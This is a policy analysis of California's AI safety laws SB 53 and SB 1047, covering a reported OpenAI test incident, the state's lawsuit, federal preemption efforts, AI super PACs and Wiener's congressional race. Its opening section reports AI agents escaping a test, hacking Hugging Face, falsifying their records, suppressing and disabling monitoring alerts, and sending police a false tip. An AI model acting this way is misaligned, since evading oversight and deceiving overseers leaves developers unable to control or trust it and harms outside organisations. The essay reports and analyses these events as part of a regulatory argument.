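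SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". So although KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, the exclusion arguably did not apply to agents that hid their activity from OpenAI.

The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. I think hundreds of agents escaping a test, working together and falsifying their records is fairly strong evidence that it did, though a lawyer for OpenAI could answer that breaking into a single technology company falls far short of killing 50 people. Snow gave the state's view before METR published its findings in late August. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident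 involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address the deception category.

A report to the state would have added little in this case, because OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. The reporting rule matters more for incidents that a company keeps quiet. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. According to the state's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got that number from an investigation, even though SB 53 had been in force the whole time.

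OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those agents were doing ordinary work, so OpenAI would find it even harder to invoke the exception for evaluations. If the agents used deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI should have filed a report, but the public cannot know whether it did.

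### What would SB 1047 have done?

Any answer has to be inferred, because SB 1047 never took effect and no court interpreted it. It also assumes that the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting. The bill's final text required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The incidents it listed included a model acting in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in had not increased that risk, but its case would have been weaker than under SB 53.

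SB 1047 would also have required reasonable care. The Attorney General now alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, used a flawed test environment, and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he could prove that, he would have had a good argument under SB 1047 that the company was careless, and he could have asked a court to order better containment. He might also have sought a fine, because the bill's large penalties applied to violations that caused harm, including harm to property. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But he would have had to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate against a critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure that does $500 million in damage, and a much smaller break-in would only have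 been evidence of that.

Some of SB 1047's best-known provisions would have made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face. The ban on dangerous releases did not apply to a model that was still in testing. The shutdown rule would have required OpenAI to be able to switch off its agents, but the company says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

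Outside audits would have started in 2026, though the first might not have been finished by July. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not match its promises. Auditors would also have had a legal mandate, while METR and Redwood Research got access because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Calvin thought they did a good job but noted that their report barely discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

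A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, "very roughly", have sped up state AI policy by two years. That is more modest and easier to believe than the claim that the bill would have prevented the attack. With the bill in force, California might have had trained auditors, official guidance and some experience of handling incident reports by July 2026, but none of this would have guaranteed that OpenAI's network was secure.

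After the break-in, Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Khanna still thought the federal government was the right regulator. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". But the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident. The break-in exposed a gap in that definition, and fixing it would take a new bill.

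### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

A year after asking Newsom to accept European or federal commitments in place of state rules, OpenAI called on 21 August 2026 for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

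OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as ones involving conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, and the latest accident is a natural place to start when amending a law. But the definition would leave out agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which the state says also happened, and the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

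OpenAI also changed its argument about who should regulate. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, the company now favored "reverse federalism" without substantial federal legislation, in which states adopt compatible protections that could become the basis of a national standard. Asking for compatible state rules still fits its old complaint about a patchwork. But OpenAI now also accepts that a state need not wait for Congress, which Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued against the company two years earlier.

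An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. Asking for them might also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. OpenAI could have all of these motives, and they don't make the proposed changes worse.

From a safety group's point of view, the bigger problem was that the changes reported from OpenAI's post included neither audits nor wider whistleblower protection. Monitoring by the developer still works only if the developer notices a problem and admits it. Calvin told Mission Local that passing SB 1047 would have let California start on mandatory audits and a duty to prevent loss-of-control incidents. In July, Calvin had told KQED that it seemed "pretty nuts" for OpenAI not to know how to stop its models from doing the same thing again.

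### The Attorney General's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and sued it on 16 November 2026. He claims that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other law covers public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger or obstruct a community and that a court can order someone to remove. Neither the first page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53.

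SB 53 could still play a role. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the unfair competition law because it violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could support that claim. The state's allegations that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it misled the public about how securely it tested its models would both fit. Whether either alleged act also breached SB 53 depends on whether the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework and whether the danger met SB 53's high threshold.

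I suspect Bonta chose the older laws mainly because they can do more. SB 53's fines are very small for a company like OpenAI, while a nuisance claim can lead to an order to make its testing safer. The older laws also don't require him to prove a risk of 50 deaths.

Other authorities and private groups have also turned to older laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of attorneys general said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack,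 including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt the development of new models, which goes far beyond anything SB 1047 would have required.

OpenAI said Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents.

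If that is accurate, it supports the critics of SB 53, because even an Attorney General with subpoenas had trouble getting facts that a stronger law might have required companies to report. The suit also partly supports Mowshowitz's 2024 argument that a careless AI company would face lawsuits with or without SB 1047. Companies that opposed the bill's "reasonable care" standard as too uncertain may now have to defend themselves under nuisance law, which gives even less guidance on how to test an AI model. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's theory.

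### Wiener and Chan

The law's weaknesses became an issue in the race for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Wiener's opponent was Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. In early October they argued over which of them would regulate AI more aggressively, according to *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026). *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in another debate Wiener said he had already regulated AI, while Chan questioned his independence from an AI-backed group that was spending millions to support him.

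They also argued on stage about the San Francisco Public Press's reporting that late amendments had watered down SB 53. The outlet was unimpressed by how both sides handled it, and complained in the full headline of *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* (Stoll 2026) that the facts got lost in the exchange.

The Assembly privacy committee wrote that SB 53 had "been narrowed in several significant ways" to address opponents' concerns. Wiener could defend the law without denying this. He told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, and that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

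But most of the late cuts would not have mattered in the Hugging Face case. The audits that Wiener gave up would not have started until 2030, and nobody has reported that the agents stole any model weights. Broader whistleblower protection might have helped if someone outside the safety staff had noticed the irregular activity in May. Another dropped provision would have required developers to report any model that crossed one of their own danger thresholds. It might have drawn the state's attention to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models months earlier, though the Midas Project was already complaining about them in public by February.

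The more important losses came before those amendments, when Wiener replaced SB 1047's duty of care with disclosure requirements. Chan could fairly have asked whether he gave up too much, but she would have had to explain how she would have got the stronger bill past Newsom, who had vetoed it. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener won the congressional seat in November, so any attempt to repair SB 53 in Sacramento will need another author.

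## Did the SB 1047 fight provoke an organized backlash?

SB 1047 probably sped up a campaign against state AI laws that was coming anyway. Some of its opponents drafted a federal bill to ban laws like it, and people who wanted Congress to override state AI rules kept citing SB 1047 after the veto. But the politicians and investors who later voted for or funded the campaign's efforts mostly gave other reasons, some of which predate SB 1047.

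The question is whether SB 1047 caused opponents of AI safety regulation to create lasting organizations or policies. Timing alone can't show this, because a lot else happened in the two years after the bill. Founders or sponsors naming SB 1047 as their reason would be much better evidence, as would a policy designed to forbid what the bill required.

| Date | Event | Reason its backers gave |
|---|---|---|
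| June 2024 | Dean Ball and a co-author ask Congress to override state AI safety laws | Rules for AI models should be national |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove Senator Ted Cruz's ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill | Competition with China and conflicting state laws |
| August 2025 | Investors and OpenAI's president launch Leading the Future, an election fund with over $100 million pledged | To elect politicians friendly to AI |
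| August 2025 | Meta confirms a California election fund, with tens of millions of dollars planned | To support pro-AI candidates |
| October 2025 | Encode makes public OpenAI's legal demands, and White House adviser David Sacks attacks Anthropic | OpenAI cites Elon Musk's lawsuit, and Sacks cites regulatory capture |
| November 2025 | House Republican leaders consider overriding state AI laws in a defense bill | State rules threaten investment |
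| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | The country needs one standard |
| July 2026 | Congress has before it the Great American AI Act, which combines federal safety rules with a broad override of state laws | The country needs one standard |

### The campaign to override state laws

The link to SB 1047 is clearest in the early arguments for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. On 17 June 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, a post in From the New World, was blunter: "It is not enough to stop SB 1047." Its author had worked with Ball and a third writer on a draft federal bill against what they called de facto bans on open research.

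That is very direct evidence of motive, but three writers with a draft bill hardly amount to an organization. However, Ball later spent several months in the Trump White House, where he helped write its AI Action Plan.

Others cited the bill as one example among several. In September 2024, The Washington Times ran a call for preemption that attacked the California bill and an Illinois law on AI in hiring. A May 2025 Lawfare article gave SB 1047 as its example of a state trying to dictate how companies everywhere develop AI. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cited SB 1047 in support of Cruz's plan for preemption.

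Cruz's moratorium was the first serious attempt to turn the idea into law. The Senate version would have tied federal money for the states to the moratorium. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), a broad AI law that Texas had just passed would probably have put the state's share at risk. Democrat Maria Cantwell thought a loophole endangered all $42 billion of a broadband program, while supporters said the condition covered only $500 million.

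Cruz himself cited competition with China, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that if America lost the AI race, "the Chinese communists" would dominate the economy for a generation. His Senate Commerce Committee collected 11 statements of support in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. None mentions SB 1047. Five criticize a patchwork of state laws, and only the Club for Growth singles out California, along with Colorado.

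The moratorium was also far broader than necessary to stop another bill like Wiener's SB 1047, since a ban on state rules for frontier models would have been enough. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it would have nearly eliminated state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Cruz's version would also have reached laws on hiring, discrimination and other everyday uses of AI, which suggests that he and his allies objected to much more than SB 1047.

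The provision's breadth helped defeat it. Four Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, were among its fiercest opponents. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed to a five-year version but then changed her mind, according to Alvarez (2025) in a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that the provision was unpopular in both parties.

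Republicans kept trying to preempt state AI laws. At a hearing in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Cruz that state laws were "anti-innovation" and that preemption deserved a close look. A House subcommittee held a hearing that month and framed the choice in its title as a national strategy or "Californication". In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress left it out, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

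The White House became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly. By then many people in Washington wanted preemption together with federal safety rules, whereas Cruz had offered preemption alone. Congress had passed neither version by early December 2026.

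### Leading the Future and Meta's California fund

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and that it would follow Sacks's position on regulation. Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC* also names Ron Conway as a donor and says the network would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

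Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Conway and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, so many of the same people paid for both fights. That overlap doesn't show that the first fight caused the second. a16z's policy chiefs, Collin McCune and Matt Perault, gave their own history in the firm's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, from around September 2025. They talked about AI regulation for almost an hour and never mentioned SB 1047.

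McCune's account begins in early 2023. That fall, AI executives asked the Senate for regulation and talked about disaster, and Congress, McCune said, "absolutely freaked out". President Biden's executive order on AI followed, and McCune blamed it for many of the "bad bills" in the states. McCune saw ten years of well-funded work by effective altruists behind all this, and said the firm was now trying to catch up. McCune attributed the donation to Leading the Future partly to the more recent defeat of Cruz's moratorium, which had convinced the firm that the industry was badly organized.

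There are signs that SB 1047 mattered more to the firm than this account suggests. McCune said a patchwork of state laws had been its biggest fight for "the last year and a half or so", which would put the start in early 2024, about when Wiener introduced the bill. The firm published its agenda for startups that July, at the height of the dispute. Anjney Midha, a partner, said on the firm's podcast at the time that it was hard to overstate how "blindsided" founders and investors felt. The firm had also just hired Kevin McKinley to lead its work in the states, apparently the same man who had spoken for Meta against SB 1047.

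Even in June 2024, the firm thought the problem was bigger than one bill. In *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) called the bill "the tip of the iceberg" and pointed to more than 600 other AI bills around the country.

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, chose as their first big target Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, they named that act, not SB 1047, as a clear example of the state laws that would "open the door for China". SB 1047 may have had an indirect influence, since RAISE was one of the bills that followed it. But New York might well have produced a bill that the same donors opposed even if California had never considered SB 1047.

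The investors also had a model to copy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, showed in 2024 that a large fund could punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's main donors. Investors who had already used this strategy for crypto did not need to get the idea from the fight over SB 1047.

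Meta's fund is the best remaining candidate for a direct response to SB 1047, because Meta had fought the bill and the fund was for California politics. But Meta had other reasons to care about the legislature, which also regulates social media and privacy. The fund's launch shows that Meta expected more trouble from California's government, but we can't tell from it which bill had caused the most trouble.

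### What the money bought

The pledges were larger than the early receipts. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* reported in January 2026 that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The two men gave another $25 million between them by April. *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, also from Bloomberg Government, linked that money to the industry's fear of a growing patchwork of state rules.

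A rival network called Public First wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress during the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had written a law it strongly opposed, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two groups together, or 42 percent of their primary spending. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulated.

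It then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. An analyst at the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and AI that no one asked for. The industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race that fall was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

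Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million. In October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be too harsh, because a super PAC can influence politicians simply because they fear it. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that the crypto funds' power in Congress rests largely on fear. She also warns that such groups inflate their records by spending on races their candidates were always going to win. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats too, so a long list of winners would be weak evidence of its strength.

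### The subpoenas and Sacks

The events of October 2025 had more to do with SB 53 than with SB 1047. Calvin, by then at Encode, said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages, including ones about SB 53. The bill was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived. Other groups that had criticized OpenAI, including the Midas Project, reported similar demands.

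OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so some questions about the connection were reasonable. It is much harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure required Encode's messages about a safety bill. Calvin thought the company was trying to intimidate its opponents, but whatever its motive, the episode involved only one company's conduct in one lawsuit.

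Sacks mainly criticized Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 the month before. He accused it of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it, and blamed it for the rush of state AI bills. Critics had made a similar charge against Hendrycks and Gray Swan in 2024, but the charge was already common in Washington by the time Sacks made it, and he was complaining about state bills in general.

### Would it have happened anyway?

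Soares thought SB 1047 might have hardened Cruz and other politicians against regulation, though he was unsure how much. Cruz's summer 2024 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, gives that theory little support. Cruz attacked the Biden administration, European regulation and AI companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors, and he warned that China would benefit. He did not mention California's bill, although the state Senate had passed it two months earlier.

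The statement is also evidence against Soares's view that supporters lost credibility by avoiding talk of extinction. Cruz mocked people who warned of "the entire annihilation of the human race" and called such dangers theoretical. McCune complained about executives who told senators that everyone might die. Both men said they were reacting to blunt warnings, and a bill that discussed extinction more openly would have given them more to react to.

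The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the bill a larger role, tracing much of the debate over state regulation of frontier AI to the controversy over SB 1047. That account of the debate is sound, because SB 1047 was the first American bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models and gave both its imitators and its opponents a specific proposal to argue about. But most of the state bills that preemption would have blocked did not address extreme risks.

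Even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047, Colorado's governor would still have signed a broad AI discrimination law on 17 May 2024, four days before the California Senate voted on the bill. He almost immediately asked Congress to override the Colorado law. A law that companies must obey is a stronger reason to organize than a bill that California's governor vetoed. By September 2025, states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California, according to *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025).

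The 2024 election mattered even more because it gave Republicans the White House and both houses of Congress. They could then put a moratorium into a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes. The new administration wanted a single national standard and saw AI mainly as a race with China. None of this depended on SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed before the election.

The moratorium would very likely have happened without SB 1047, and some version of Leading the Future would probably have formed too. But the specific argument that states must not regulate frontier models might have come later or in a weaker form. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told Congress that its first step should be to preempt state rules for frontier labs and models. He cited Ball and Rozenshtein's article, published in the middle of the SB 1047 fight, to argue that state officials lack the expertise for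 the job.

Thierer was also an early advocate of a moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits Thierer with first proposing a "learning period" in 2024, during which governments would create no new AI regulators or licensing schemes. SB 1047 would at one stage have created such a regulator, but Thierer's proposal also covered many other state measures.

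The evidence therefore suggests that the SB 1047 fight accelerated the backlash, rather than causing it or merely coinciding with it. The evidence is strongest for preemption, because some of the people who developed the idea said explicitly that they were reacting to SB 1047. For the super PACs, the evidence is timing and shared donors, which would look much the same if the donors had been reacting to Biden, Colorado and New York. The super PACs' silence about SB 1047 doesn't settle the question, because a group that wants support from both parties gains more by talking about China than about a vetoed bill. A founder's emails or a donor memo from 2024 could still change this conclusion.

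### Public First and Anthropic's money

Safety supporters responded to Leading the Future by launching their own political fund, Public First, a few months later. It has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. In 2024 the sponsors of SB 1047 had relied mostly on lobbyists, petitions and well-known scientists. Two years later their side backed Bores and outspent the industry's fund almost two to one in his race.

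Much of that growth came from Anthropic, which gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. Reuters reported a $20 million donation in July 2026. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic says the nonprofit may not spend the company's donations on elections.

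This condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because a gift for one purpose frees other money for another. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported in October that Public First Action had put "another $3 million" behind Wiener, so its total was higher than that. If the group kept to Anthropic's terms, the money came from somebody else, but Anthropic's gift could still have freed that money for Wiener. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety raise the same concern, but it is stronger here because Congress may soon regulate Anthropic.

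Zhou noted that the $3 million might exceed everything Chan had raised for her own campaign. Like Chan, a local group hostile to Wiener objected to his backers. The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice* made the broader complaint that much of his $5.7 million in campaign funds came from technology executives. It cited a poll in which 6 percent of California voters had a very favorable opinion of the state's big technology companies and a quarter had a very unfavorable one.

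These critics saw little difference between money from Anthropic, which wanted more regulation, and money from Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted less, because both came from the AI industry. Supporters of SB 1047 had presented themselves as outsiders facing a rich industry, which is harder to do when one of the largest AI companies provides much of their funding. But without that money, Leading the Future would have been almost unopposed.

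### Wiener goes to Washington

Wiener won Pelosi's old seat on 3 November 2026, and Chan conceded the next day, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The race was close, and Pelosi had endorsed Chan.

A month later Wiener set out an agenda that went well beyond either of his California bills. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to act within its first 100 days and now says that "we are running out of time". He would block AI systems from improving themselves until strong safeguards exist, "if ever" in Lotz's summary. He also wants "a real regulator" and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for research and training, which SB 1047 did not include.

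These plans would be expensive for Anthropic, which makes it hard to argue that the company simply bought a friendly vote. Amodei wants only to slow the use of AI to build better AI, while Wiener would stop it for now. But a cap on training would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the company may have expected Wiener to settle for less.

Wiener's win shows that writing SB 1047 did not end his career. He had angered the technology investors who fund many California campaigns, and the most powerful Democrat in his city had opposed both the bill and his candidacy. His win might encourage legislators in other states who are considering similar bills.

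Wiener's narrow win tells us much less about what voters think of AI safety. San Francisco is one of the most Democratic cities in the country, both candidates were Democrats, and each promised to be tougher on AI than the other, so a voter who wanted strict regulation could have chosen either. Wiener was also well known for his work on housing, had been in the state Senate for a decade, and had more than twice Chan's campaign funds before counting outside groups. Because he had these other advantages, his narrow win is weak evidence that AI helped him.

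One member of the House can't do much alone. Pho points out that Wiener joins a Democratic majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but that as a freshman he will have little say over what reaches the floor. Bores had a similar record and about $15 million in support from the same network that backed Wiener, but he lost. In two expensive races, the network has backed legislators who wrote well-known state AI safety laws, and one of them won.
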